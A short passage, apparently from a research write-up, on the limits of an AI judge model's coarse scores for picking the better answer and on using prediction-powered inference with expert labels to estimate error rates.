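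Part of the judge's weakness came from its coarse scores. It used only about 20 values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons, so the choice between them was random. In a separate test with 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which answer was better raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. Those pairs included 500 easy ones that inflated the result, and the gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates.

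A researcher can measure the correlation within prompts only if experts label at least two candidates for the same prompt, including some that the judge did not pick. This leaves fewer labels for estimating the error rate of the returned outputs, which is usually more efficient with one label per prompt.

A judge that is poor at choosing among answers can still help estimate the error rate. Prediction-powered inference averages over prompts, so it can use differences between prompts. With a correlation of 0.47, each expert label would be worth up to 1.28 labels used without the judge. This holds only if the correlation stays at 0.47 among the answers the judge picked, and selection can lower it, as training did in Zhou's experiment.
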